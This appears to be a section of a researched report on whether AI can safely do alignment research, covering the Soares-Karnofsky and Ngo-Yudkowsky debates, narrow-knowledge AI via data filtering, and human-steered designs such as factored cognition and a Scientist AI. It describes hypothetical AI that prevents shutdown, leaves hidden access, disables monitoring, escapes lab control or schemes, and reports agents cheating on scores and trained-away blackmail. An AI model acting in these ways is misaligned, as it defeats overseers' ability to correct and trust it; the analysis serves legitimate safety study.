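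1. Research that moves the field forward needs insights well outside anything in the training data.
2. An AI reaches such insights by pursuing instrumental subgoals and reflecting on its aims.
3. An AI needs far more training to avoid harmful acts reliably in unfamiliar situations than to pick up those subgoals.

A model could learn to analyse 1,000 neurons the way Anthropic's researchers analysed ten. A harder task is deciding what to do next when there are many observations and the plan gives no guidance. Soares thinks the habits that help here are general ones, such as getting a full picture of the problem, gaining knowledge that might be useful later, and finding and removing obstacles.

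A researcher in this position also asks what the work is for. Soares finds it hard to separate changing a research plan to fit one's goals from changing the goals themselves. An AI that tries to work out what it really wants could settle on something its developers never intended. He mainly has in mind an AI that develops new concepts and ways of thinking, as people often do in research, rather than one that rewrites its own code.

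Karnofsky puts Soares's confidence in this view at about 85%. This is a demanding figure, because all three claims have to be true. Each would need a probability of about 95%, given the ones before it:

$$0.95^3 \approx 0.86$$

Karnofsky can imagine someone reaching about 70% after thinking about it in much more detail. Soares adds that his overall pessimism about AI doesn't depend on this argument, because he sees several separate ways for things to go wrong.

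### Learning to imitate Alice

To find out where they disagreed, the two discussed a training method that Karnofsky had chosen to be simple and relatively safe. Developers take a model about 1,000 times the size of GPT-3 and train it to predict text until it can do a top alignment researcher's work. They then use a little reinforcement learning, perhaps ten episodes, to make it act exactly as one particular researcher, called Alice, would. Alice pursues some instrumental subgoals, but she doesn't do terrible things, so both men agree that a perfect imitation of her would be safe.

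Karnofsky pictures the model as a collection of small pattern-matchers, and training strengthens the ones that help it predict. The early patterns are shallow. When someone asks Alice for her favourite colour, she says blue, and when she finishes with one neuron, she starts on another. Eventually these patterns run out. The model has to predict what Alice does when she has decoded every neuron in a network and needs to work out how they fit together. According to Soares, one of two things then happens:

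- **The model succeeds through instrumental subgoals.** It has learned to gather knowledge, keep options open and remove obstacles, because Alice does this and so does nearly everyone else in the training data. It keeps doing so when it goes beyond its training, since this is how it makes progress.
- **The model ambles around.** It does things that look like Alice's work but lead nowhere. It might decode the first neuron again, pick a neuron in some other network, or write at length about what it has done.

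The model also has to predict what Alice would refuse to do. She wouldn't murder someone for research money, even if nobody would ever find out. But an Alice who secretly wanted to turn the world into paperclips wouldn't murder people for money in ordinary life either, because it is a poor way to get what she wants. The model can therefore predict Alice correctly and still be wrong about why she behaves well. The mistake would matter only in situations the training data never covered, such as when the model has learned enough to take over the world.

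Soares also expects training and experience to correct some errors more than others. An AI that is bad at gaining resources can notice that it isn't gaining any, but it gets no similar feedback when it has misunderstood Alice's morals. Soares had already argued that alignment doesn't generalise as well as capabilities do, and this would be one reason why.

If this method had at least a 20% chance of producing a safe and powerful AI, Karnofsky would expect some more realistic methods to share its advantages, so developers might simply get lucky. If the chance were 10% or less, he thinks they would need a major advance in interpretability, oversight or training.

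A later review of the post adds that even a faithful copy of a person may not be safe, because many people would abuse unlimited power. The copy would therefore have to be good enough to do the research without reproducing what the person would do in every situation. The reviewer isn't sure such a copy is possible, but concludes that neither side has a decisive case.

### When the AI only writes plans

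The idea that danger comes with the task itself had already come up in September 2021, when Ngo and Yudkowsky debated whether an AI could do alignment research without being much of an agent. Ngo suggested a planner that writes down plans for people to read but never carries them out. Yudkowsky replied that this makes no obvious difference. In his example, a superintelligence designs a tiny machine, and a laboratory makes the same thing whether the AI sends it the DNA sequence directly or a person reads the sequence and retypes it into an email.

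Ngo tried several other restrictions:

| Ngo's suggestion | Yudkowsky's reply |
| --- | --- |
| The planner considers only hypothetical situations | This would be noticeably less dangerous, but someone could describe the real world to it as a hypothetical |
| It gives only a short, high-level plan | The danger depends on how hard the planner had to work to find the plan, however short it is |
| It spends 99% of its effort on the problem and 1% on manipulating people | For a system that designs nanotechnology, 1% is enough to kill its operators |

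Yudkowsky gave these replies in one conversation and asked readers not to present any of them as his main argument. He was also discussing a very ambitious task. He wanted an AI to stop everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world, perhaps within three months to two years of the first one.

*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a dialogue based on a conversation with the alignment researcher John Wentworth, applies the idea to an oracle asked for a plan to cure cancer. If every possible plan were ranked by how likely it is to work, most of the plans near the top would involve acquiring resources. Most ways of doing this conflict with human values, because those values are complicated and a plan can succeed without respecting them.

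A researcher might hope to read 100 plans and choose a good one. If a share $p$ of the oracle's plans are both effective and safe, the chance that at least one of the 100 is good is:

$$1-(1-p)^{100}$$

A random sample of 100 plans is almost certain to include a good one if half of all plans are good, but has only about a 1% chance of including one if one in 10,000 is. In the second case, even if the sample did include a good plan, the researcher would still have to recognise it among 99 bad ones.

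The value of $p$ depends on how the oracle generates plans. A language model tends to suggest plans like ones people have already written, and these are good enough for many tasks. If someone asks for 100 ways to test whether a model flatters its users, most will probably be dull and harmless. The argument is stronger when nothing people have tried comes close to working.

Ngo tested the dialogue's argument by replacing "cure cancer" with other tasks, from beating a chess grandmaster to taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same form each time, but it fails for chess, since chess programs search for powerful moves without harming anyone. Ngo therefore asked why curing cancer, or solving alignment, should be dangerous if chess is not. Another commenter answered that programmers can confine a chess program's search to the board because they can describe every legal move, but nobody can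 do this for a plan that involves people, money and laboratories.

Yudkowsky's remarks in 2021 suggest a rough ranking of research tasks by danger. He thought an AI might prove a theorem somewhat beyond human reach by combining many shallow patterns with a deep search, without becoming a dangerous kind of agent. Science is more dangerous because it requires hypotheses about the real world. If the AI also designs experiments, it has to look for actions with particular consequences, which is planning. Analysing data it did not help collect falls between proof and active science. He considered "solve alignment for us" even more dangerous than designing nanotechnology, because it seemed to require writing AI code and modelling human psychology in great detail.

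### Does research require an AI to rethink its aims?

A new result doesn't always need the kind of insight Soares has in mind. AI systems have recently proved open conjectures, and those proofs can't have been in their training data. This shows that an AI can produce something new and valuable in a narrow search. It doesn't refute Soares, because an AI can build a new proof from familiar steps and use a checker to confirm that it works. Much of the alignment research in earlier sections, such as labelling features and writing variations on a test, needs even less novelty.

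The claim about rethinking is more plausible when researchers don't know the right approach. A comment under Karnofsky's post gives an example from mathematical research. The commenter spent several weeks trying to prove that a probability distribution had to take a specific form, then became convinced that it didn't. The commenter then asked why the result had seemed worth proving. Perhaps that form had useful properties, and a more general form might have a weaker version of them.

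The commenter says that researchers do this over minutes when a calculation fails, and over years when a whole approach does. The habit becomes risky when an AI applies it to its instructions. Suppose developers ask an AI to make future systems corrigible, meaning that they let people correct them or switch them off. The AI finds that corrigibility as originally defined is impossible, so it asks why it wanted corrigibility and how else it could get the same thing. If its real aim is only a rough version of what the developers intended, it may find a loophole that satisfies that aim without doing what they wanted.

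Even so, the commenter gives the argument much less weight than Soares does. It seems to the commenter that Soares thinks progress is limited mainly by how quickly people notice and abandon wrong ideas. The commenter thinks it is limited more by the search for useful partial models among enormously many possibilities, and that replacing the wrong parts of a model is then relatively quick. If so, an AI could do much of the slow work by suggesting partial models in single answers, while a person decides when to give up on an approach.

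Karnofsky goes further and thinks an AI could do alignment research of almost any quality while remaining unreflective and "dumb in many ways". He relies partly on his own sense of how creative work happens, and partly on conversations with machine learning researchers who, he believes, understood Soares's intuition and rejected it. He says he is very unsure about this second reason. But the exchange changed his mind somewhat, and he now finds Soares's argument much more reasonable than earlier ones based on theorems about rational agents.

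The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested lacked the habit the commenter describes. They settled for weaker claims instead of looking for another way to answer the question. Their papers resemble the work of the model that ambles around, which supports the view that open-ended research requires rethinking. But an AI might keep its rethinking within the task, just as a mathematician can give up on a lemma without wondering whether to give up mathematics.

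Alignment may be a harder case than mathematics because its subject is goals and values. The later reviewer reports that thinking about alignment led them to reflect a lot on their own values and hopes for the future.

### Is restraint harder to learn?

Karnofsky thinks a realistic amount of training may be enough to make an AI avoid obviously harmful acts. Leike's colleagues successfully trained away blackmail, which fits this view. But Soares's claim is about situations that differ greatly from training, and we can't learn much about those from a test designed to measure a known fault.

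The weak-to-strong study, in which agents kept finding new ways to cheat, gives his side some support. An agent could tell from its score when a trick failed, but not that the researchers would object. None of these tricks was catastrophic, though, and reviewers rarely caught cheating by later agents, which had more safeguards. The results show that an AI can be better at pursuing a goal than at understanding the rules, but they don't rule out closing that gap with more training.

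Soares's own confidence comes from an imaginary game. He proposes a way for the AI to go wrong after training, and his opponent describes a training example that would have corrected the fault. Soares then proposes a subtler failure, or a shallower lesson that the AI could have learned from the same example. He wins if the opponent has to rely on strange and unlikely training data. He expects to win, but he concedes that both players are making everything up and that it is hard to agree on whose proposals are less plausible. Researchers can now play parts of this game with real models by training one on chosen examples and then testing it in unfamiliar situations.

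### Subgoals within a task and goals that outlast it

Almost any research agent pursues instrumental subgoals in a weak sense. For example, an agent might save a copy of its data to keep its options open during a project. An agent that still aims to keep its options open after the project ends is very different.

| Subgoal | Within a research task | After the task, or beyond it |
| --- | --- | --- |
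| Gain resources | Requests another GPU to finish an experiment | Keeps using the GPU for something else |
| Keep options open | Saves the raw data | Leaves itself hidden access to the system |
| Avoid interruption | Saves its progress in case of a crash | Prevents people from switching it off |
| Rethink its aims | Replaces a failed lemma with a weaker one | Decides that a different goal matters more than the research |

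Soares's first two claims could be true of everything in the middle column without any of it being dangerous. His argument also requires that habits that help with a task become aims the AI applies more widely. He expects this to happen because the habits are general. A model learns to remove obstacles from examples of every kind, so there is no obvious reason it would remove them only in a laboratory.

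But a goal can cause harm without outlasting its task. An agent whose only goal is to finish a task by a deadline might still disable its monitoring to do so. Ending the session limits how long this can continue. If each session starts afresh, as in Chen and colleagues' work, the agent has to carry plans forward through notes that people can read. Neither measure removes a tendency that training has built into the model, so the tendency would return in every new session.

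### What evidence would help

Karnofsky suggested that Soares should change his mind if an AI were the main contributor to an alignment paper about as impressive as the weaker entries on a list of work Soares respects. The list includes a Redwood Research paper on how a language model identifies indirect objects. The AI would have to be trained with methods similar to those of the time, and still seem silly in important ways or show few signs of reflection. Humanity would also have to still exist. A clever trick wouldn't count, because the paper has to show that the AI can wrestle with the problem.

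He also said he would move towards Soares's view if AIs were often the lead authors of work as interesting as an average paper in *Science* or *Nature*, while nothing comparable appeared in alignment. Soares is less hopeful about getting a clear answer. He considers much existing alignment work hopeless, so the two men could read the same AI-written paper and each feel that it confirmed his own view.

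The results up to late 2026 don't clearly meet either test. Chen and colleagues' agents reached a target that people had set, while Kirgis and colleagues' agents had more freedom and failed. AI has meanwhile made fast progress in mathematics, which looks a little like the pattern that would worry Karnofsky, but proofs are also easier to check and to train on. Researchers could separate these explanations by looking at fields unrelated to alignment where results are as hard to verify as in alignment. If AI does equally badly in those fields, its poor performance isn't specific to alignment.

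AI systems have also changed since these discussions. The later reviewer questions why Karnofsky expected a small amount of reinforcement learning to be enough, given its importance in o1 and o3. Heavier use of reinforcement learning brings training closer to the kind both men considered dangerous. In 2021, Yudkowsky thought the first dangerous AI probably wouldn't look exactly like GPT-3, partly because giving GPT-3 more computing power couldn't make it search more deeply. Newer models can spend hours thinking about one problem. If such models did groundbreaking alignment research and stayed within their limits, this would be stronger evidence against Soares's view than the same result from a pure imitator.

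How long an agent can work tells us less about whether it has goals of its own. Ngo imagined an agent that does experiments well for a few hours or days but loses track of its aim after a week or a month, because nobody trained it to remember for that long. Yudkowsky answered that models can exceed such limits; as he recalled, one trained on passages of about 380 tokens had coped with about 4,000. Agents now work for days, but an agent can spend five days raising a score because people told it to and have no goals once it stops.

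A more direct test would measure, across several generations of models, how often a model abandons a failing approach in an open-ended project and finds a better way to reach the same goal, and how often it exceeds its permissions in situations unlike its training. If Soares is right, models will tend to exceed their permissions more often as they get better at rethinking failed approaches, unless developers find a way to prevent it. If successful rethinking rose from 10% to 60% of projects while violations stayed rare, the result would favour Karnofsky's view. However, a model might behave well because it recognised the test, and small violations are a poor guide to what it would do with a real chance to seize power.

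### Which alignment work the argument affects

The argument hardly applies to work where people already know the method, such as labelling features, running fixed tests and grading transcripts. It also applies little to searching for a proof of a fixed statement, which Yudkowsky himself thought might be possible without a dangerous agent. Criticising a safety argument usually doesn't require a plan.

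Audits and searches for training methods carry a higher risk that the agents will develop goals of their own, because the agents have to find ways around obstacles. But people set the target, and most of the steps are familiar. A weak agent that tries many variations on known methods doesn't need to rethink its purpose. The risk grows if developers give the same task to a much more capable agent, though by how much may depend on how much the agent knows about the world outside its task.

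The argument applies most strongly to finding new concepts when the old ones fail, steering a research programme, and working out how to align systems far more capable than people. For this work, the 0 to 4 autonomy scale can be a misleading guide to danger. A request for a complete plan to align a superintelligence is at level 0 if the model answers once and stops. If Soares and Yudkowsky are right, answering it could still be more dangerous than a week of level 3 work on a sycophancy score, because a good answer would require a far more powerful search.

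## Could an AI with narrow knowledge do the work?

A chess program can't seize power, however hard it searches, because its knowledge is limited to chess. A powerful AI that does research might be safe for the same reason if developers limited its knowledge. They would be trying to avoid dangerous generality, which means knowledge and skills broad enough that an AI could do catastrophic harm if it tried.

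In OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), Jan Leike and two colleagues wrote that an AI needs human-level ability only in the relevant fields to do alignment research as well as people do. They expected such "narrower" systems to be easier to align than general-purpose ones.

In "Our Approach to Alignment Research", OpenAI proposed using language models, which have much broader knowledge than a chess program, partly because they learn a lot about human values from the internet. It suggested building on future versions of WebGPT (which browsed the web to answer questions), InstructGPT (which followed instructions) and Codex (which wrote code). It also listed a serious objection to its plan, that the least capable models that can help with alignment research may already be too dangerous if they aren't properly aligned.

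OpenAI has since moved towards general models. In July 2023, it announced a Superalignment team, co-led by Leike, and promised the team 20% of the company's computing power. Leike said the first problem to solve was aligning "GPT-N+1", the next generation of general model. By 2026, OpenAI had general models that could browse, follow instructions and write code.

### Yudkowsky's two objections

Yudkowsky considers alignment research one of the worst jobs to give an AI. Carlsmith quotes his list of what the work requires: AI design, human psychology, game theory, computer security, and detailed thought about how AI systems fail. An AI could use the same knowledge to escape control. Security skills would help it break out of a laboratory's computers, psychology would help it persuade the staff, and knowing how AI systems fail would help it work out which warning signs people look for.

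For comparison, Yudkowsky describes a project to make adults more intelligent, in which an AI would search for useful changes to human proteins. This AI would only need to understand biology. He thinks this narrowness would reduce the danger, but that the project would still probably kill everyone involved.

His second objection, from a long list of reasons for pessimism that he published in 2022, is that an AI too weak to be dangerous is also too weak to help:

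1. Within about two years of the first group gaining the ability to build a world-destroying AI, several others will have it too.
2. A careful group that builds only weak, safe systems doesn't stop the others.
3. The careful group's AI must therefore do something powerful enough to stop them.
4. Nothing that powerful is safe merely because the AI is weak.

He remarks that a sponge is very safe too, but building one doesn't prevent anybody else from destroying the world.

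The third step sets a very high standard for what counts as helping. A better test for deception wouldn't stop a reckless company, but a careful company could test its next model with it, and governments could require everyone to use it. The objection is strong against a plan in which one narrow AI has to save the world, but weaker against using narrow AIs for parts of a research programme that people run.

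Time could still be a problem. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan*, a critique of OpenAI's approach, lists requirements similar to Yudkowsky's: reasoning about human goals and values, advanced machine learning engineering, and dealing with an adversary. It predicts that little time will pass between the first AI that can help with a science as immature as alignment and the first superhuman AI.

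Carlsmith accepts that alignment research involves more dangerous subjects than most science does, and counts this in favour of plans that use AI for narrower work, such as enhancing human intelligence. But those plans would generally require companies to slow AI development a lot. They would also mostly produce smarter people, who can't work at computer speed or make copies of themselves.

He adds that the most advanced models have already read about psychology, game theory and security in their training data. Doing alignment research makes them engage with these subjects more, but he thinks the extra risk is worth taking. This is a good answer to someone who would build the broad model anyway. It doesn't show that the model is safe, or give a reason to build it if a narrower one could do the job.

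### Better at science than at seizing power

Ngo doesn't expect an AI that does groundbreaking science to be narrow by today's standards, but he hopes it will be much better at science than at taking over the world. He points out that humans came to dominate the planet without first proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture. Evolution directed human intelligence more towards building societies than towards mathematics, and developers might be able to give an AI the opposite emphasis.

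A simple model shows what this depends on. Suppose an AI needs a research skill of 60 to be useful and a takeover skill of 80 to seize power, and that it gains $k$ points of takeover skill with every point of research skill. An AI with research skill $s$ is useful but can't take over if

$$60 \le s < \frac{80}{k}$$

If $k$ is 0.5, this range runs from 60 to 160, which gives developers plenty of room. If $k$ is 1, it runs only from 60 to 80. If $k$ is 1.5, the upper limit is about 53, so every AI that is good enough to help is also able to take over. Yudkowsky's second objection amounts to saying that this last case is the real one. Ngo accepts that the range has an upper limit, because a sufficiently general AI could seize power even if that were its weakest skill. He asks whether the first AI that can do the task falls within the range.

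The comparison with human history is only weak evidence about $k$. One commenter replied that people may have failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis first because few were trying. A fairer comparison would be with a history in which proving it was humanity's main goal. Another researcher, commenting on a draft of Ngo's wider argument, thought predicting the world and influencing it might have more in common than surviving among chimpanzees and doing science do. If so, training an AI to do science would also make it better at gaining power.

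$k$ probably differs between kinds of research. It may be low for proofs, which Yudkowsky also ranked as less dangerous than science.

### What each kind of work requires

| Work | Knowledge the AI needs | Knowledge it could lack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proving a fixed theorem | Mathematics and a formal language such as Lean | People, security, current events |
| Labelling features | A little about every subject the studied model has read about | Advanced skill in any of them |
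| Searching for training methods | Machine learning and programming | Most of politics, biology and psychology |
| Writing realistic tests | How people talk, work and get into trouble | Most advanced science |
| Auditing for hidden goals | How training shapes a model, and how people and models deceive | Depends on the hidden goal, which nobody knows beforehand |
| Judging overall safety | All of the above, plus how the evidence fits together | Very little |

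These entries are estimates based on the tasks described in earlier sections, since no experiment has measured the least knowledge each task requires.

A theorem prover is the best candidate for a narrow AI, but somebody else would have to do the hardest part, which is stating the theorem. Yudkowsky says that anyone who can state the theorem needed to prove alignment is already 99.99% of the way there. Stating it takes an understanding of what people want from an AI, which the prover could lack.

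Labelling features takes broad but shallow knowledge. To label a feature that responds to text about viruses, a model has to recognise such text but doesn't have to know how to modify a virus.

An auditor needs much more than narrow knowledge. In Anthropic's auditing game, the investigator had to recognise odd advice on many everyday subjects. Audits for scheming also require knowledge that an AI could misuse. If it knows how a model might hide sabotage in ordinary code, it can look for that sabotage, but it could also carry it out.

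A company could divide the work so that no single AI has all this knowledge. One model could prove theorems, another could tune training methods, and a third could write dialogue for tests, while people fit the results together. Dividing the work is harder for an overall safety assessment, because people are most likely to miss the connections between studies, and a narrow model can't identify connections to subjects outside its knowledge.

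It may also be hard to keep an AI within its subject. In the discussion under *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe*, a commenter suggests that an AI that designs a fusion rocket from general principles is probably not dangerous. The reply is that confining an AI this way is extremely difficult because science usually deals with the real world. Alignment research has one advantage here, since most of its experiments run on computers and need no laboratory or factory, but an AI trying to escape would also start on computers.

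### Removing knowledge from a model

Developers have three main ways to make a model narrower. The easiest is to limit its tools, for example by cutting off web search. This restricts what the model can do and look up, but doesn't remove any knowledge it gained in training.

A second option is unlearning, in which developers train a finished model to lose particular knowledge. The knowledge usually comes back easily. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, cite several studies in which a few steps of further training by an attacker undid the unlearning. They consider a capability extremely hard to remove once a model has it.

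The third option is to filter the training data so that the model never learns the subject. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this with biology that could be relevant to weapons. They had a language model list suspicious terms from about 24,000 documents. Their strictest version removed every training document with at least two of these terms, which was 8.42% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. A milder version sent suspicious documents from the final phase to a small classifier, which returned about half of them to the training data.

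They then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on either filtered or unfiltered data, using the same amount of text for each. The filtered models did poorly on questions about the removed subject but showed no measurable loss in unrelated abilities. They also resisted an attacker who trained them on 300 million tokens of the missing material, over ten times more than models with other safeguards could withstand. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

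Those models were small, and even the unfiltered one scored only about 50% on a four-choice test of the subject, where guessing gets 25%. The filtered models could also use dangerous information included in the prompt, so a search tool could undo much of the protection from filtering.

This last finding may be useful for alignment research. A team could keep general knowledge of computer security out of a model and supply a few pages on the one program it has to examine. The model no longer has those pages when the session ends. This would work for a fact or a manual, but probably not for a skill that takes thousands of examples to learn.

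Rathi and Radford tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology, which is a harder separation. Deleting whole documents wastes good text and misses short passages in otherwise harmless pages. GPT-2, for instance, learned some French from phrases scattered through English documents. They therefore had a classifier mark individual tokens and kept the model from learning from the marked ones.

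They measured the effect by how much computing an ordinary model would need to predict medical text as well as the filtered one. To match their largest token-filtered model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, an ordinary model would need only about 1/7,000 as much computing as the filtered model had used. When they deleted documents instead, the figure was about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss on biology or other subjects. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging, although their largest model was still tiny by current standards.

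*DETER* (2026) uses the excluded text instead of discarding it. During the original training, periodic updates suppress what the model would learn from this text. These updates are meant to make it harder to teach the model the subject later.

None of these experiments removed the knowledge that worries Yudkowsky most. Medical text is fairly easy to recognise, but psychology is in almost every novel, email and argument on a forum. A filter strict enough to remove it would leave little ordinary language to train on. Security is similarly hard to separate from programming, because finding a bug and finding a weakness to exploit take many of the same skills.

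Text about AI safety tests would be easier to filter. A model that had never read about auditing games might be worse at recognising one. But an AI that designs or runs audits needs this material, so developers would have to keep the model that does the research separate from the model under test.

### General models have overtaken specialised ones

Experience in mathematics and coding so far suggests that general models work better than narrow ones. In mathematics, general models such as GPT-6 Astra have gone well beyond what the specialised AlphaProof did in 2024. OpenAI had a dedicated coding model in 2022, whereas Anthropic now relies on Claude, a general model, for coding.

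Yudkowsky said in 2023 that he used to think the first general intelligence would contain several specialised systems, but that enlarging one simple design had worked first. He considered this bad news for alignment because people understand less about what goes on inside a system built that way.

This record doesn't show that an AI needs to know about people to do mathematics, because companies have spent far more on general models, which they can sell more widely. A specialised model with the same budget might have done as well. The filtering studies suggest that a model can be kept from learning one subject and still learn the rest. A direct test would train two large models with equal computing power, one of them without text on security or AI design, and compare their proofs. If the narrower model did as well, that would mean today's best provers are broad for commercial reasons and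 don't need that breadth to write proofs.

Switching from broad to narrow training data would still be expensive. Filtering the data costs little, but the developer has to train a new model from scratch on what remains, and a company that also wants a general model to sell would have to pay for both. Until a developer does this, models that know far more than the task requires will do most alignment research, and developers will have to limit the models' goals rather than their knowledge, by giving them short, well-defined tasks.

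## Research designs that keep the goal with people

An AI can know a lot about psychology, security and machine learning and still do nothing until someone asks it a question. Several research designs depend on this. A person sets the research goal, and the AI supplies text, predictions or answers without carrying a goal from one request to the next.

### Steering a text predictor by hand

The 2023 essay *Cyborgism* proposes working with base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no reinforcement learning. A base model drifts off its subject and loses track of where a text was going. Companies train these habits away to get a reliable assistant, but the essay argues that this also makes models more goal-directed and less varied. It suggests leaving the model as it is and having a person provide the direction:

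1. The researcher writes an opening, such as "The main weakness of this test for deception is".
2. The model writes several continuations.
3. The researcher deletes the bad ones, keeps one and edits it if necessary.
4. The model continues from there. If the text reaches a dead end, the researcher goes back to an earlier point and tries another branch.

A tool called Loom shows all the branches as a tree. If a researcher chooses among five continuations at each of six branching points, they read only 30 short passages but select one of $5^6 = 15{,}625$ possible texts. The model's erratic output is useful here because only the chosen branch has to be good.

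The essay's claim that the human is "the only one steering" is too strong. If the text so far sounds like it was written by someone with an agenda, the model will continue in that person's voice, and the researcher has to notice. But the model has no memory outside the text, so deleting a branch removes whatever direction that branch was taking.

The researcher also has to read everything, which limits the method to small amounts of text. The essay warns against the obvious way to speed this up, which is to train a model on the researcher's recorded choices, because the result would be an agent. It compares the problem to making a missile more accurate, where better shape and aim help up to a point but a computer that corrects the course in flight helps much more. The slow human step therefore keeps the goal with the person. It is unclear whether the method speeds up alignment research, since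 the essay admits that much of its evidence is anecdotal.

### Asking what a future paper would say

A predictor might also produce a whole piece of research at once. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) compares a language model to a system that predicts what a set of cameras will show. The "camera" is the process that collects text from the internet, and the prompt is what it has recorded so far. The model infers what kind of world would produce those words, then predicts what comes next.

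To get alignment research this way, someone could:

1. write the title page of an alignment paper dated 2030
2. add details that make a trustworthy author likely, such as a respected researcher's name
3. have the model predict the rest of the paper
4. check the result like any other paper

In a similar example, Hubinger and colleagues show the model a researcher starting a project and ask for the outcome a year later. To predict this well, the model has to work out what the researcher would do during that year, so a good enough model could produce a year of research in a single answer. Current models may not be able to do this because they were trained only on text from the past. If asked for a paper from 2030, a model might write a present-day paper and date it 2030.

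The prompt can describe only what can be directly observed, so a researcher can ask for a paper that won a prize but not for one that is correct.

A more serious problem is that the predictor may predict an agent. Suppose it expects AIs to write 30% of alignment papers in 2030, and expects an AI's paper to be ten times as likely as a person's to contain a breakthrough. If someone asks for a breakthrough, the probability that the predicted author is an AI is:

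$$\frac{0.3 \times 10}{0.3 \times 10 + 0.7} \approx 0.81$$

Even a model with no goal of its own will write what a schemer would write if the AI it is imitating would be scheming. This problem gets worse as the requested work gets more impressive.

Hubinger and colleagues recommend prompts that make the model predict what people would write, not what an AI would write. Asking for a paper from next year rather than 2030 would help, and so would asking for a smaller advance. Adding "written without AI" would help less, because a paper written by an AI could include the same phrase. These precautions also limit what the method can do, and Hubinger and colleagues claim only human-level and slightly superhuman abilities for it. They are unsure whether a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, as most chatbots are, still behaves like a predictor.

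### Splitting a question into small tasks

Another option is to give each worker, human or AI, such a small part of a problem that none of them needs to know the overall aim. The research organisation Ought called this factored cognition. It works as follows:

1. Someone splits a question into smaller ones that make sense on their own.
2. They split those again until each takes only a few minutes.
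3. A new worker answers each small question without seeing the rest.
4. Others combine the answers, level by level, into an answer to the original question.

For example, "Is this model honest?" might become thousands of questions like "Do these two replies contradict each other?"

Ought tested a related idea on people between September and November 2018. Its write-up, *solving math problems by relay*, describes how each player worked on a programming problem for ten minutes, then passed the code and notes to someone who had never seen the problem. According to Ought's *Factored Cognition*, the problems resembled those on Project Euler, a website of math puzzles that people solve by programming. The players solved some of them, but less efficiently than one person working alone.

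One participant recalls opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and sometimes spending the full ten minutes reading it. Players made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. One of the organisers later said there wasn't much to conclude, because the choice of problems, the teams or the software could each have caused the difficulty.

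The result is even weaker evidence about AI, since a model can read ten pages in seconds. Much like relay players, the agents that Chen and colleagues built started each round afresh from notes and a leaderboard, and they found good training methods. But each agent knew the overall aim and had time to run a complete experiment.

Splitting problems into steps can help a model solve ones it would otherwise get wrong. The research group EleutherAI gave GPT-3, a model from 2020, arithmetic problems with nested expressions. With one level of nesting, GPT-3 solved 66% of the problems when they were split into steps and 15% when it had to answer directly. With three levels, it solved 17% and 2%, respectively.

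Accuracy fell in both cases. Splitting a question can itself lower accuracy, because one wrong step can spoil the final answer. If a question needs 50 steps and each is right 95% of the time, all 50 are right only about 8% of the time ($0.95^{50} \approx 0.08$). Checking each step helps, but it takes more work and won't catch a badly chosen split.

Even when work is split into small tasks, the whole system can still have a goal. A program that repeatedly reads the workers' answers and chooses the next question can pursue a goal that no single worker has. The goal stays with people only if they decide how to split the work or set the rules for splitting it in advance.

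### An AI that explains instead of acting

The deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, with Cohen and other colleagues, argues in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, ways to affect the world, and a preference for some outcomes over others. They propose a Scientist AI that would be intelligent but have no preferences, and would be able to do nothing except give probabilities.

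The system has two parts, a world model and an inference machine. The world model proposes theories that could explain the data and gives more weight to those that are short and fit the data well. Each extra bit in a theory's description halves its starting weight, so ten extra bits make it 1,024 times less likely before any data come in. The inference machine then answers questions by averaging over the weighted theories.

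Suppose someone asks how likely a chatbot is to lie when users can't check its answer. A theory with 70% of the weight puts the chance at 5%, and a rival with 30% puts it at 60%. The answer is:

$$0.7 \times 0.05 + 0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.215$$

An AI that relied on the leading theory alone would say 5% and miss most of the risk.

The Scientist AI would also treat "someone wrote that the chatbot is honest" and "the chatbot is honest" as separate statements. People could then ask about the facts themselves, which they can't do with a predictor of camera images or text. The AI would answer each question with no memory of earlier ones.

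### Choosing an experiment by expected information gain

Bengio and colleagues also describe how such a system could weigh the theories and suggest experiments that would best tell them apart. A separate copy estimates whether each experiment could cause harm and blocks the risky ones. People then run an experiment, add the result to the data, and ask the system again.

The value of an experiment here is its expected information gain, which is how much it should reduce uncertainty about the theories on average. For theories $T$, an experiment $e$ and possible results $y$:

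$$\text{IG}(e) = H(T) - \sum_y P(y \mid e)\, H(T \mid y, e)$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits:

$$H(T) = -\sum_t P(t)\log_2 P(t)$$

A chatbot that praises bad essays might be flattering people who claim to be experts or people who sound upset. If these two theories are equally likely, the uncertainty between them is 1 bit.

In one possible test, a calm user claims to be an expert and submits a bad essay. The chatbot would praise the essay 90% of the time if the expert theory is true and 10% of the time if the other theory is. Either result leaves one theory at 90% probability and the other at 10%, which reduces the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.47 bits. The expected information gain is therefore $1 - 0.47 = 0.53$ bits.

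In another test, the user hints at some experience and sounds slightly disappointed. The rates are 60% and 40%. Either result leaves 0.97 bits of uncertainty, so the gain is only 0.03 bits. It would take at least 19 tests like this to match the expected gain from the better test.

Real research has too many possible experiments to score one by one, so Bengio and colleagues would train one network to estimate the gain and another to propose experiments where the estimate is high.

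Information gain doesn't measure how much a question matters, though. Suppose people think there is a 1% chance that a model is scheming. Their uncertainty is only 0.08 bits, so even a perfect test for scheming can't provide more information than that on average. An AI that ranked experiments only by information gain would prefer the test about flattery. People have to choose the question first, or say how much worse a mistake about scheming would be. A test can also be very informative about two theories that are both wrong, so someone has to ask whether the list is missing a theory.

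### When questions come in a loop

A user could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by asking it what an agent would do to reach a goal, carrying out the answer, reporting the result and asking again. The conversation would serve as the agent's memory, as it does with an ordinary language model.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that another copy of the Scientist AI check every question and answer, withholding any answer whose estimated probability of harm exceeds a set limit. They add that technical measures aren't enough without laws and other social safeguards. The check can block dangerous steps, but it doesn't stop someone from building an agent whose steps each look harmless.

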